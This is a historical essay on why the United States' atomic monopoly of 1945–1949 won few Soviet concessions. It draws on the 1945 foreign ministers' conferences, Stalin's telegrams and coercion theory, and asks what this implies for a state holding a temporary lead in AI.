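# Why the American atomic monopoly of 1945–1949 won few concessions from the Soviet Union, and what that implies for a temporary AI monopoly

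## The atomic monopoly and what the United States wanted from it

The American atomic monopoly was the period in which only the United States had atomic bombs. It began on 16 July 1945 with the Trinity test in New Mexico, the first atomic explosion, and ended on 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. During those four years the United States and the Soviet Union, which had been allies in the war against Germany, fell out over who would govern Eastern Europe, the future of Germany and how to control atomic weapons. The United States did not get the settlement it wanted on any of these questions, even though it alone could destroy a city with a single aircraft.

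A state might one day hold a temporary AI monopoly, a period in which its AI is far more capable than any rival's. Whether that state could turn its lead into concessions depends partly on why the United States mostly could not when it alone had atomic weapons.

### Four years and five people

Harry Truman became president in April 1945, when Franklin Roosevelt died. James Byrnes, who became Truman's Secretary of State in July, expected the bomb to strengthen his position in negotiations. Henry Stimson was Secretary of War. Joseph Stalin made the decisions for the Soviet Union, and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, did most of the negotiating.

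Truman was at Potsdam, outside Berlin, for a conference with Stalin and the British when he received news of Trinity, the first atomic bomb test. He told Stalin about the test on 24 July. According to the U.S. State Department's *The Potsdam Conference, 1945*, Stalin already knew of the bomb program from his spies and held to his positions. Historians have often attributed Truman's own firmness at the conference to a belief among the American negotiators that the bomb improved their bargaining power. American aircraft bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August, and Japan surrendered on 14 August.

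The monopoly ended with a secret Soviet test at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. William Burr (2009), an analyst at the National Security Archive, describes how the US Air Force, the Atomic Energy Commission and scientific intelligence staff detected it. On 23 September 1949 Truman (1949), in *Statement by the President*, told the public that an atomic explosion had occurred in the Soviet Union, and added that his government had always expected other nations to develop the weapon eventually. The date was still a shock. According to Burr, the test came one to four years earlier than American analysts had forecast. (The reference work American Foreign Relations gives fifteen years, which is hard to reconcile with the forecasts Burr describes.) So officials in Washington knew their lead was temporary, but they thought they had somewhat longer to use it than they did.

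### Where the armies stood

Soviet troops had settled much of Eastern Europe's political future before the first atomic bomb exploded. When Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin met at Yalta in February 1945, the Red Army occupied nearly all of the region, and the commentary in Milestone Documents' *Yalta Conference Joint Statement* concludes that Moscow could therefore dictate the governments there. Moscow had already set up a Communist-run provisional government in the Polish town of Lublin, while a rival Polish government sat in exile in London. The three leaders acknowledged the military situation in the agreement they signed, which refers to Poland's "complete liberation by the Red Army" (Wilson Center Digital Archive, *Yalta Conference Agreement, Declaration of a Liberated Europe*, 1945).

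The Western armies, meanwhile, went home. Within nine months the US Army shrank from over eight million men to under two million, according to *American Foreign Relations*. In 1945 Churchill asked what would happen in a year or two, when the British and American forces had melted away and Russia might choose to keep two or three hundred divisions in service. By 1948, according to *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a book chapter on the military balance, the United States had 114,550 army and air force personnel in Germany, with the fighting strength of about two divisions. The Soviet Union kept 30 to 35 divisions in Eastern Europe and another 135 to 140 at home.

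Division counts overstate the Soviet advantage in ground forces. American intelligence rated a Soviet rifle division at half the combat power of an American infantry division, and most Soviet divisions were below full strength. But the chapter's conclusion that Western ground forces could not have defended the Continent holds even if Soviet strength was well below what the counts suggest. In November 1948 Truman approved a policy paper estimating that the Soviet armed forces could overrun continental Europe in about six months. Moscow held the territory in dispute and could also threaten territory that Washington cared about much more.

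### Three aims

The oldest American aim was freely chosen governments in Eastern Europe, which Stalin had agreed to at Yalta, five months before the Trinity test. In the Declaration on Liberated Europe, the three leaders promised to help the liberated peoples form broadly representative interim governments and then hold free elections. For Poland, they specified "free and unfettered elections as soon as possible", with universal suffrage and a secret ballot. The agreement was weak on enforcement. An American draft in the U.S. State Department's *Bohlen Collection* would have had the three governments "immediately establish appropriate machinery" to carry out their joint responsibilities, but the signed version committed them only to consult together.

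Truman restated the aim in New York on 27 October 1945, with warships in the Hudson and aircraft overhead. Time reported his pledge that the United States would refuse to recognize governments that a foreign power had imposed by force. He named no other penalty, and the New Zealand Evening Post's *U.S. Foreign Policy* (1945) records his admission that in some cases it might be impossible to prevent such an imposition.

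Washington also wanted an acceptable settlement in Germany, though its aim there shifted over time. At Potsdam the Allies confirmed four occupation zones (American, British, French and Soviet), agreed to disarm the country, put off a national government indefinitely, and set up a Council of Foreign Ministers to draft the peace treaties. Roosevelt had gone along with Soviet demands for heavy reparations, but Truman and Byrnes now insisted that each power take them only from its own zone, because they feared wrecking the German economy as the Versailles settlement had done after the First World War. Over the next two years the two sides' ideas of Germany grew further apart. According to American Foreign Relations, the Soviet leaders wanted a weak, undivided and not necessarily Communist Germany that would depend on Moscow, while the Americans wanted a Germany tied into a uniting Western Europe,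 even if that meant splitting off the western zones as a separate state. George Marshall, Secretary of State from 1947, held that the United States could not accept German reunification on terms likely to let the Soviet Union dominate the whole country. He regarded such domination as the greatest threat to Western security.

The remaining aim was international control of the bomb, which meant placing atomic materials and plants under an international authority so that no state could build bombs in secret. In a radio address on the day of the Nagasaki bombing, Truman said that the weapon was "too dangerous to be loose in a lawless world", and that the United States and Britain would keep the secret until they had found means of controlling it. In December 1945 the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers jointly proposed a commission to negotiate such means, and on 24 January 1946 the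 UN General Assembly voted unanimously to create the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission (UNAEC). American policymakers believed control required inspection, which meant letting foreign inspectors into the Soviet Union. Control also required Stalin to give up a weapon he had ordered his scientists to build as fast as they could. The United States was offering to surrender its monopoly, so in this negotiation it could trade the monopoly as well as threaten with it.

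### Deterrence and compellence

These aims required different things of Moscow, which affects what a threat could achieve. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished deterrence, the use of threats to stop an opponent from starting something, from the use of threats to make an opponent do something, such as withdraw or hand over a possession, for which he coined the word compellence.

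His example of deterrence is the Western garrison in West Berlin. The troops only had to stay where they were. What they were there to resist was unmistakable, and the other side had to decide whether to start a fight. His example of compellence is from June 1945. French forces under Charles de Gaulle had occupied the Aosta Valley in northern Italy, against Allied plans, and had announced that they would treat any attempt to remove them as a hostile act. Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it left the valley. The French withdrew because they depended entirely on those supplies.

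Truman's move worked partly because he could begin it at once and keep it up without much difficulty. Schelling thought compellence usually requires this kind of action, because the side making the threat has to act first and then keep going until the opponent gives in. An atomic bomb is very poorly suited to this. Schelling argued that a threat to throw a large bomb unless somebody moves is not believable until the bomb is thrown, "and by then the damage is done."

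Compellence is also harder to specify. "Stop where you are" needs no further detail, but "go back" requires saying how far and by when. A demand that Soviet troops stay out of the American zone of Germany would have been easy to state and check. A demand for free elections in Poland left open which parties could stand, who would count the votes and what the Red Army should do in the meantime. The threatener also has to promise, believably, not to shoot if the opponent moves back a mile, and not to demand a second mile afterwards.

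Sechser (2011), in *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, collected further reasons why scholars expect compellence to be harder than deterrence. Giving in may invite more demands, it humiliates the target in public, and people tend to fight harder to keep what they have than to gain something new. Eastern Europe fits all three reasons fairly well. Germany was a mixed case, since keeping the western zones out of Soviet hands required only deterrence, but getting Soviet agreement on the whole country required compellence. International control also required compellence, because Moscow would have had to stop a program already under way and open its territory.

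### A simple model of a threat

A little notation keeps the parts of a coercive threat separate. It is an aid to thought and no more than that, because nobody can measure these quantities and nobody in 1945 calculated with them. The starting point resembles a game that Daniel Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, first presented in a 1959 lecture. The target of a threat chooses whether to resist or comply, and if it resists, the threatener chooses whether to accept that or punish. Four quantities bear on the target's choice:

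- p is the chance, in the target's eyes, that the threatener will carry out the threat if the target refuses. This is the threat's credibility.
- D is the damage the target would then suffer.
- V is the value to the target of what the threatener demands.
- R is the cost of the further demands that yielding would invite.

A target that refuses keeps V but faces an expected loss of p × D. A target that yields loses V and, on top of it, R. So it yields only if

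p × D > V + R

Once the target has refused, carrying out the threat makes sense only if the threatener gains more than it loses.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the target values what is demanded at 30 and expects giving in to invite later demands that would take another 20. It will then give in only if it expects to lose more than 50 by refusing.

| Threat | p | D | p × D | V + R | Target's choice |
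| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Modest and nearly certain | 90% | 80 | 72 | 50 | Yields |
| Enormous and doubtful | 4% | 500 | 20 | 50 | Refuses |
| Twice as enormous, equally doubtful | 4% | 1,000 | 40 | 50 | Refuses |
| Twice as enormous, no later demands feared | 4% | 1,000 | 40 | 30 | Yields |

The threat to do 500 units of damage fails where the threat to do 80 succeeds, because the target barely believes the larger threat. It would still fail if the damage were doubled. Raising p above 10 percent would help, as would combining the larger D with a convincing assurance that no second demand will follow. When Truman put pressure on de Gaulle, p was close to 1, D was modest but grew daily, and the French themselves described what was at stake, V, as a "minor frontier adjustment".

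p could be as low as 4 percent because the target can examine the threatener's condition too. Suppose that by punishing, the threatener would gain 60, perhaps in reputation, and lose 300, perhaps in a war that loses it Western Europe. A target sure of those numbers would set p at zero. The 4 percent reflects its doubt about them, or about whether the threatener will act sensibly. Ellsberg described threats as inherently implausible because carrying them out would hurt the threatener, and he listed ways around this: binding oneself irrevocably, putting up something one would forfeit by backing down, leaving the victim unsure what would be rational, or appearing irrational. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, apply similar reasoning to nuclear weapons. They argue that compellent threats work better when the challenger could seize what it is demanding and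 would lose little by carrying out the threat, and that nuclear weapons help with neither.

R deserves as much attention as p, and it can work against the stronger side. Sechser's *Goliath's Curse* observes that states usually make compellent threats against much weaker opponents and often fail anyway. A target worries that appeasing an aggressor will give it a reputation for giving in. The challenger could offset this with side payments or a smaller demand, but strong challengers tend to lack the information to judge how much is needed.

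The inequality simplifies in at least two ways. It treats p and D as independent, though a more destructive threat may well be less believable because the threatener would lose more by carrying it out. It also treats V as given, though the threatener chooses what to demand, and the United States demanded a lot. Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* treats the choice of demand as the central problem: a coercer wants the largest concessions it can get but also wants to avoid a war, and larger demands make war more likely.

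### What counts as failure

The monopoly failed in the sense that Washington got far less than it sought. By August 1949 the Soviet Union had imposed Communist regimes across most of Eastern Europe, Germany was dividing into two states, and the negotiations on international control had produced no agreement. Poland did not hold free and unfettered elections until 1989. The outcome in Germany was closer to what Washington wanted, since American officials had come to prefer a western Germany tied to Western Europe over a united country under Soviet influence.

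This is a looser test than the one in Sechser's data, where a compellent threat requires an explicit demand backed by a threat of military force. The United States often made explicit demands but seldom backed them with an explicit atomic threat. The gap may therefore reflect both threats that Moscow defied and threats that Washington never made.

Whether the bomb deterred anything is a separate and harder question. Observers can see whether a threat meant to change an opponent's behavior worked, but, as a lecture outline from UC San Diego notes, when nothing happens it is hard to know whether deterrence was the reason. The Soviet Union did not invade Western Europe in these years, but it may never have intended to. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb whose verdict *The Soviet Union versus the United States* endorses, thought the monopoly had probably made Moscow more cautious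 about using force, for fear of starting a war, and less willing to compromise, for fear of seeming weak. The second fear is R. If Holloway is right, the bomb may have helped to deter Stalin while making him harder to compel.

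## Byrnes, Molotov and the conferences of late 1945

Atomic diplomacy means using possession of the bomb to gain advantage in negotiations, whether by open threat or by implication. Byrnes first had a real chance to try it in September 1945, when he faced Molotov at the Council of Foreign Ministers in London five weeks after Hiroshima. They met again in Moscow in December. The London conference collapsed, and the Moscow one produced agreements that mostly suited Stalin.

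### What Byrnes expected, and why Stimson disagreed

Byrnes was fairly open with his colleagues about his hopes for the bomb. Stimson wrote in his diary entry for 4 September that Byrnes was counting on "the presence of the bomb in his pocket" to carry him through the conference. John McCloy, the Assistant Secretary of War, got the same impression from a long talk with Byrnes. Bernstein (1975), in *Roosevelt, Truman, and the Atomic Bomb, 1941-1945*, points out that Byrnes had no reason to posture in front of these two men, since both favored moderation and international control. Byrnes apparently had no plan for how the threat would work and seems to have assumed that the bomb's existence would be enough.

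Stimson had once thought much the same. *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005) recounts that in May he told McCloy the United States held a "royal straight flush" in its dealings with Moscow, and that a day later he was thinking of the bomb as the "master card" of American diplomacy. He had changed his mind by September 11, the day the London conference opened, when he handed Truman a letter and a memorandum on the subject.

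At Potsdam, Stimson had asked Truman whether the United States could safely share the bomb with a police state. By the time he wrote the letter, he believed that the bomb could not serve as a "direct lever" for changing that state, because Moscow would resent a demand for internal reform so much that reform would become less likely. In *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, Stimson (1945) warned that if the Americans kept negotiating with "this weapon rather ostentatiously on our hip", Soviet distrust would grow and Moscow would work harder on its own bomb. He estimated that the Soviet Union would need between four and twenty years to build one, and it took four. He cared less about the date than about whether the Soviet Union would by then be a cooperative partner.

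Stimson proposed taking an offer directly to Moscow after talking to the British. The United States would stop improving and making bombs if the other two governments agreed to do the same. It would also impound its existing bombs if all three agreed that none of them would use one without the others' consent. He wanted to keep the proposal out of any large international conference because he thought the Soviet leaders would not take small states seriously. Stimson admitted that the approach was a gamble on Soviet good faith and might let Moscow start producing bombs a little sooner. But he still saw the bomb as useful in bargaining, and called the fact that Americans had created it a "most potent lever" for getting Moscow to accept a plan for controlling it. He wanted to offer American restraint on the bomb in exchange for Soviet restraint, while Byrnes wanted to keep the bomb in the background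 of an argument about Romania.

Byrnes did not yet want such an approach. According to the U.S. State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Secretaries of State, War, and Navy* (1945), just before leaving for London he had begged Stimson not to recommend that Truman raise international consultation in a forthcoming message. So he arrived at the conference with an implied threat and nothing to offer on atomic energy.

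### The London conference

The ministers had come to draft peace treaties with the European countries that had fought on Germany's side. Ernest Bevin represented Britain, Georges Bidault represented France, and China also sent a delegation. Stalin directed Molotov by telegram, often more than once a day. *The Allies are Pressing on you to Break your Will…* (Pechatnov, 1999) includes long extracts from these exchanges. The two men normally settled such matters in the Kremlin and left nothing on paper, so this written record exists only because they were apart.

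The first serious dispute was over Romania and Bulgaria. Both had pro-Soviet governments, and the United States and Britain refused to conclude treaties with them until they included a broader range of parties. The U.S. State Department's *United States Delegation Minutes of the Fifteenth Meeting* (1945) record Byrnes and Molotov's argument of 21 September. Byrnes said that Petru Groza's government in Romania had taken office after Molotov's deputy, Andrei Vyshinsky, gave the king two and a half hours to install it. Molotov called that hearsay. He said that Washington had diplomatic relations with Franco's Spain, so its real objection to Groza must be that he was friendly to the Soviet Union. Byrnes answered that the United States had recognized the governments of Finland and Poland, which were also friendly to the Soviet Union.

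Byrnes then said that the United States "could do nothing about the government of Rumania" except to say that it saw no freedom there. This was an odd remark from someone counting on an implied atomic threat. The only penalty he attached to a Soviet refusal was that Romania would go without American recognition and a treaty, which Stalin had already decided he could accept. On 12 September Stalin had told Molotov to make no concessions on Romania. The next day he reasoned that if the Western Allies alone signed a treaty with Italy, the Soviet Union would have a precedent for signing treaties alone with its own satellites. If the session ended without major decisions, he wrote, "we should not be afraid of such an outcome either."

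Byrnes came closest to making an atomic threat in a joke to Molotov on 13 September. Molotov had asked whether he had an atomic bomb in his side pocket. Byrnes replied that Southerners carried their artillery in the hip pocket, and that if Molotov did not stop stalling, "I am going to pull an atomic bomb out of my hip pocket". Molotov and the interpreter laughed. A few nights later Molotov remarked that Byrnes had two advantages he could not match, eloquence and the atomic bomb. During the conference he also said, falsely, that the Soviet Union had the bomb, and an associate hurried him out of the room.

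Bernstein thinks Molotov staged that last scene and interprets all of these jokes as signs of Soviet fear. He may well be right about the fear, but the hip-pocket remark had almost no content as a threat. Byrnes asked only for an end to stalling. He did not mention Romania or set a deadline, and Molotov could laugh it off without consequence. In the simple model of a threat, Molotov had no reason to put p, the chance that Byrnes meant it, much above zero.

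The Soviet Union did not scale back its demands, either. Stalin had Molotov claim a trusteeship over Tripolitania, part of Italy's former colony of Libya, based on a letter from Byrnes's predecessor that the Soviet side read as a promise of support. Byrnes did not think the letter was such a promise. He said he could call Britain eligible to hold trusteeships and still refuse it the trusteeship of "the moon and the sun" without breaking his word.

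Molotov also demanded an Allied control council for Japan, where General Douglas MacArthur held sole authority. The Americans refused to put this on the agenda. Stalin called their refusal "the height of impudence" and considered hinting that he would withdraw his representatives from Japan. The Red Army occupied Romania and the Americans occupied Japan. Neither side got anything in the country the other occupied, and the bomb made no visible difference to either result.

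### Four against one

A point of procedure stopped the conference. On the opening day Molotov had agreed that France and China could join in discussing all of the treaties, though without a vote. The Potsdam agreement had confined each treaty to the countries that had signed the armistice with the defeated state, which in practice let France deal only with Italy and China only with Japan. On 21 September Stalin sent Molotov a harsh reprimand, dropping the familiar form of address and complaining that Molotov had given Byrnes the chance to talk of majorities and minorities. The next day Molotov told the other ministers that they must correct "the mistake of September 11" or he would discuss no more treaties. Truman and Attlee, the British prime minister, appealed directly to Stalin, who pretended he had to ask Molotov for his position and then endorsed it.

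Byrnes suspected a pretext. Pechatnov finds some support for this in the telegrams, since Stalin was willing early on to sacrifice the session if he did not get what he wanted. But Pechatnov also thinks the anger was genuine. Stalin preferred a group of three, in which he could play the British off against the Americans, and disliked facing four potential opponents.

Molotov's *Telegram from the People's Commissar for Foreign Affairs of the USSR* (1945), sent on 19 September, fits this explanation. He reported attempts to intimidate the Soviet delegation, by which he meant the suggestion that the other four could settle matters among themselves. This had come to nothing because they could decide nothing without the Soviet Union. He did not mention the bomb, and neither does Stalin in any of the telegrams from September to December that Pechatnov quotes. This tells us little about Stalin's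 private fears, since on 20 August he had put Lavrenty Beria, one of his most powerful lieutenants, in charge of a committee to speed up the Soviet bomb. But it does suggest that his main worry at the London conference was isolation.

Byrnes also tried reassurance. On 20 September he offered Molotov a treaty that would keep Germany demilitarized for 20 to 25 years, to answer Soviet fears of a German revival. Molotov wanted to pursue it if the Americans moved on the Balkans, but Stalin told him that Byrnes wanted to distract them from Japan, win formal Soviet consent to an equal American role in Europe, and undermine existing and future Soviet alliances there. He instructed Molotov to insist on a similar pact against Japan first. Stalin would not have believed any promise from Byrnes that giving in would end the matter.

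### Stalin's preference for a failed conference

On 27 September, with the talks deadlocked, Stalin told Molotov that the Allies were trying to break his will and that he should be completely adamant, even if the Americans offered some concessions, because they would only be seeking serious ones in return. Stalin said that the session might achieve nothing, but that "a failure of the conference would mean the failure of Byrnes", which he saw no reason to grieve over.

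Molotov (1945), in *Telegram from Foreign Affairs of the USSR, V.M. Molotov*, agreed the next day that failure was better than significant concessions, but he was readier than Stalin to make a deal. He would ask for early diplomatic relations with Romania and Bulgaria and a short timetable for the control council in Japan, and he thought movement on either the Balkans or Japan would be enough to start negotiating. He also believed he could put pressure on Byrnes, who apparently wanted to show that the Council's first session had been a success.

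On 1 October the British ambassador to Moscow, Archibald Clark Kerr, brought Molotov a compromise. Britain would send a new envoy to Romania and Bulgaria and recognize both governments if he reported favorably, while France would take a full part in the treaties. Molotov refused, mainly because of the provision on France, and reported this to Stalin in a further *Telegram from the People's Commissar for Foreign Affairs of the USSR* (Molotov, 1945). Stalin approved and advised him to take it easy: "We will lose nothing, only they will." The conference broke up without a communiqué.

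The Americans were about as willing as the Soviets to see the talks fail. Byrnes was ready to compromise at one point, but he could not overcome the opposition of John Foster Dulles on his own side. Byrnes later wrote that the Soviet leaders had counted on the American public's desire for peace and had thought he would not dare go home with nothing. Each side believed that the other needed a success more. An atomic monopoly is not much help in such a contest, because the threat is to let the talks fail, and both sides know that either can do so at once.

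### Stalin's lesson from the autumn

Stalin still wanted to bargain after the London conference. He recalled his representative from Japan and canceled Marshal Georgy Zhukov's visit to the United States, but he favored accepting Truman's proposal that American and Soviet troops leave Czechoslovakia at the same time.

Stalin made conciliation dangerous for his subordinates. In November he rebuked Molotov for provisionally accepting an American voting procedure on Japan. He also condemned the publication in *Pravda*, on Molotov's orders, of a Churchill speech full of praise for Stalin. The foreign press then reported that Molotov had relaxed censorship. On 6 December Stalin wrote that he could not consider such a comrade his first deputy. Molotov wept in front of his colleagues and sent Stalin a letter of repentance.

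On 9 December Stalin closed the affair by writing that, in dealing with the United States and Britain, "we cannot achieve anything serious if we begin to give in to ...". Pro-Soviet parties had just won elections in Bulgaria and Yugoslavia, and he was sure that Moscow would have lost both countries had it wavered. He was describing almost directly what R stands for in the model, the harm from inviting further demands, and he judged it to be very great. After what had happened to Molotov, Soviet negotiators had little reason to suggest that it was smaller.

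### The Moscow conference

Byrnes moved first to repair the breach, proposing that the American, British and Soviet ministers meet in Moscow. He did so without clearing it with the British, who resented it. Stalin saw the absence of France and China as an Allied retreat from their position in London. The three ministers met from 16 to 26 December.

| Issue | London, September | Moscow, December |
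| --- | --- | --- |
| Romania and Bulgaria | The United States and Britain refuse treaties until both governments are reorganized | Small changes to both governments, opening the way to Western recognition |
| Peace treaties | Deadlock over the role of France and China | Agreement on how to hold a peace conference, with more countries taking part than Moscow had wanted |
| Japan | The United States refuses to discuss a control council | A Far Eastern Commission and an Allied Council |
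| Atomic energy | Byrnes wants no talks with Moscow | Agreement to propose a UN commission |

On Romania and Bulgaria, Byrnes settled for much less than he had demanded in London. The existing governments stayed, with minor changes. Molotov told Soviet missions abroad that the decisions strengthened both governments, and that the "small concessions" in them would allow Britain and the United States to recognize the governments soon. Moscow also made some concessions on the peace conference and the atomic commission, but according to Pechatnov, the Kremlin thought it had gained more than it gave up.

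Byrnes's position on atomic energy had changed since the autumn. On 10 October, a week after the London conference failed, he was still telling the Secretaries of War and the Navy that they must "work out a decent peace" before any international discussion of the bomb. In Moscow he presented a draft proposal for a UN commission on atomic energy. The U.S. State Department's *United States Delegation Minutes of an Informal Meeting* (1945) show the ministers haggling on 23 December over who would supervise the commission.

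In December, Molotov wanted the proposed UN atomic energy commission to work under the direction of the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Byrnes had already conceded that the commission would report to the Council rather than to the General Assembly, but he resisted the word "direction", arguing that a body that could only make recommendations did not need any. Bevin suggested that the Council might send the commission special instructions on matters affecting security. Byrnes accepted this, but Molotov held out, and they put the question off to a later meeting. Within days they had agreed to propose the commission, which became the UNAEC. In September, Byrnes had wanted the bomb as a silent threat behind his demands on other subjects, but by December he was negotiating over the bomb itself and making concessions.

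At a Kremlin reception on Christmas Eve, Molotov made another joke, asking James Conant, the president of Harvard and Byrnes's atomic adviser, to show the guests the bomb in his waistcoat pocket. Stalin cut him off, saying that the bomb was "too serious a matter to joke about", and praised the scientists who had made it. Beria's appointment in August shows that Stalin had already been taking the bomb seriously for months, although Charles Bohlen, an American diplomat at the reception, believed that Stalin began to do so that evening.

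Truman was unhappy with the results and how little Byrnes had told him about the negotiations. He later said he had accused Byrnes of "babying the Soviets". By the end of 1945, both Byrnes and Molotov had been criticized at home for being too soft on the other side.

### The Alperovitz debate

Gar Alperovitz's *Atomic Diplomacy* (1965) made the most ambitious claim for the bomb's influence in these months. According to a sympathetic review in New Left Review, the book argues that Stimson's policy of postponing a confrontation over Europe until the bomb was ready prevailed, that the bomb then made American diplomacy firmer, and that Moscow at first gave way. The main evidence that Moscow gave way comes from Bulgaria, where in August 1945 the authorities postponed a scheduled election and enlarged the non-Communist share of the ticket. The concessions ended in London, where the Americans pushed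 for changes in Romania and Bulgaria that Stalin would not accept.

His critics disagree with him on several points. Burr notes that historians as different as Robert Maddox and Gabriel Kolko reject the claim that Truman timed the Potsdam conference to intimidate Moscow, although Truman had told a former ambassador in May that he wanted to delay the meeting until after the first atomic test. Adam Ulam, a historian of Soviet foreign policy, argued that there was no atomic diplomacy because nobody made an explicit threat. Others say American officials had only a general expectation that respect for the weapon would make Moscow more accommodating.

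The documents support Alperovitz's view of Byrnes's intentions. Stimson's diary is explicit, and Byrnes's public denial in November that he was using the bomb as a diplomatic weapon does little to contradict it. The evidence is a little narrower than it looks, because McCloy's account survives as a paraphrase in the same diary. Separately, J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the bomb's design, complained in October that Byrnes thought the United States could use the bomb "as a pistol" in diplomacy. But Oppenheimer had not been in London, and he did not say how he knew.

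The critics are closer to the truth about what Byrnes did. He never tied the bomb to a demand, and he brought little more to the conference room than the general expectation they describe. That expectation still gave him a reason to oppose Stimson's offer to Moscow when Stimson thought the offer mattered most. Bernstein, who takes a position between the two camps, argues that the expectation also made Washington more demanding. He suggests that without the bomb, Truman might have accepted Soviet dominance of Eastern Europe fairly quickly, though reluctantly. Nobody can test this, but it seems plausible because American troops were leaving Europe and the administration had few other means of pressure.

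The August concessions are harder to judge. The timing fits Alperovitz's account, and at least one New York newspaper partly credited the bomb at the time. But Washington was also withholding recognition and a peace treaty from Bulgaria, and either could have prompted a tactical delay of the election. Bernstein says only that the combat use of the bomb "may have helped". The telegrams that Pechatnov published begin in September, too late to settle the matter. In any case, the concession was small and did not last, since the pro-Soviet side won the delayed election.

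The bomb may also have made Moscow less cooperative. Averell Harriman, the American ambassador in Moscow, reported in November that the bomb had offset the power of the Red Army and must have revived the Soviet leaders' old feeling of insecurity. He thought this partly explained Molotov's aggressiveness in London. He also noted that Bulgarian Communists had campaigned in September with posters saying they were not afraid of the atomic bomb. Clark Kerr thought the Soviets reacted with "spleen" once the bomb seemed to have become an instrument of American policy. Pechatnov, drawing on the telegrams, believes Stalin saw extra toughness as the best way to devalue the Americans' new advantage.

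All three were inferring Stalin's motives, and the telegrams contain more ordinary reasons for the same behavior. Stalin regarded Romania as vital, feared being outnumbered, and thought any visible retreat would bring more pressure. The bomb probably strengthened that last belief. But his army was already in Romania, and he would very likely have kept Groza in office even if the Trinity test had failed.

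## How Soviet leaders played down the bomb

After Molotov's jokes in London and Moscow, Soviet leaders kept telling foreigners and their own public for the rest of the monopoly that the atomic bomb mattered much less than Americans thought. Meanwhile, they were spending enormous sums to get one. They played down the bomb mostly as a bargaining tactic, though Stalin probably believed parts of what they said.

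### The public line

The best-known Soviet statement playing down the bomb came in September 1946, when Stalin answered written questions from Alexander Werth, the Moscow correspondent of the London *Sunday Times*. Werth asked whether the American monopoly was among the chief threats to peace. In *Answers to the Questions Posed by A. Werth*, Stalin (1946) replied that the bomb was a less serious force than certain politicians supposed. He said atomic bombs were meant to frighten "those who have weak nerves" and could not decide a war.

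In the next sentence, which writers quote less often, Stalin conceded that the monopoly "creates a threat", but he saw two remedies. The monopoly could not last long, and the use of the bomb would be prohibited. He also publicly denied any real danger of a new war, and said that those raising the alarm wanted to scare "naive politicians" in other countries into making concessions.

The Soviet press printed the answers on 24 September, and the American chargé d'affaires sent Washington a translation (*The Chargé in the Soviet Union (Durbrow) to the Secretary of State*, 1946). Diplomatic observers in London called the interview the most reassuring statement on foreign affairs since the war ended, according to The Gisborne Herald's *Stalin's Reassuring Observations* (1946).

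Molotov was more combative on 29 October, when he spoke in New York at the UN General Assembly's *Forty-second Plenary Meeting* (1946). He had cleared the topics of the speech with Stalin two days earlier. He told the delegates that no country could count on keeping a monopoly, because nobody could lock a scientific question in a drawer. If one side used atomic bombs, he added, the other might reply with atomic bombs and something else. This was a bluff, since the first Soviet experimental reactor did not start working until that December. In the same week, Stalin (1946) answered "No" when the United Press asked whether Russia had an atomic bomb.

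In November 1947 Molotov again hinted at a Soviet bomb, telling an audience at the Bolshoi Theater that the secret of the bomb had "long since ceased to be a secret". American editors gave this huge headlines. Time's *Atomic Age* pointed out that American scientists had been saying much the same for two years. Molotov had chosen a statement that was roughly true of the science and let his listeners infer that the Soviet Union already had a bomb, which it did not.

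### Potsdam and the crash program

Stalin had shown the same calm at Potsdam, so much so that witnesses disagreed about how he responded. Holloway compares their accounts in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). Truman remembered Stalin saying he hoped the Americans would use the weapon against Japan. Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, was standing nearby and remembered only a "thank you", while Stalin's interpreter remembered a nod.

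In private, Stalin apparently took the news badly. Molotov, Marshal Zhukov and Andrei Gromyko, then ambassador in Washington, were at Potsdam, and all three later wrote or said that Stalin talked of speeding up the Soviet project. Stalin expected the Americans to use the bomb to shape the postwar settlement. According to *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, he also told Beria that Truman was "trying to exert pressure, to dominate".

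But Stalin did not act on this alarm for nearly four weeks. The Soviet project was still small. In May, Beria and the physicist Igor Kurchatov, its scientific director, had asked for about 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory. Truman's remark also left Soviet preparations for war with Japan unchanged. After Hiroshima, Stalin moved the attack forward by 48 hours because he feared that Japan would surrender first. The decree that started the crash program came on 20 August, two weeks after Hiroshima. The memoirs may therefore have moved some of the shock that Stalin felt in August back to Potsdam.

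A decree created a nine-member committee under Beria, including two physicists, and a separate directorate to manage the plants. Stalin reportedly told his scientists that Hiroshima had "shaken the whole world" and broken the balance, and that a Soviet bomb would remove a great danger. The Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995) recounts that he told Kurchatov to ask for whatever he liked. In January 1946 Stalin urged Kurchatov to work "on a Russian scale" regardless of expense. By 1951 the program employed more than 600,000 people, many of them mining or prospecting for uranium, in a country that had lost 26 or 27 million people in the war.

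Stalin would hardly have spent so much on the bomb if he had thought it unimportant. But the spending doesn't show how much he feared an American attack, because he would have wanted the bomb anyway as a mark of power and for wars he expected decades later.

Others in Moscow were openly gloomy. Werth reported that the news of Hiroshima had an "acutely depressing effect on everybody", and that some Russians thought their victory over Germany was as good as wasted. Gromyko recalled that the General Staff "had their heads in their hands". The generals feared that once the United States had ten or fifteen bombs, it could use them against the main Soviet cities and industrial centers in a war. Military plans from late 1946 and early 1947 included repelling an air attack "with the possible use of atomic weapons".

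### Yielding to an unspoken threat

Stalin's public calm makes sense given the kind of pressure he thought he was under. An explicit threat comes with a demand, so the target knows what would satisfy it. The Americans had never said what they would use the bomb for, so Washington could see any Soviet concession, on any subject and for any reason, as proof that the pressure from the bomb was working.

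In the simple model, this makes R, the loss from the further demands that yielding would invite, very large. In an invented example, the Americans want something Moscow values at 5, and Moscow sees a 2 percent chance that refusing would lead to an attack in which it would lose 500. The expected loss from refusing is 10, so if this were the only dispute, Moscow should give way. But if Moscow expects that losing this dispute would mean losing five more of the same size, R is 25. V + R is then 30, which is more than 10, so Moscow refuses.

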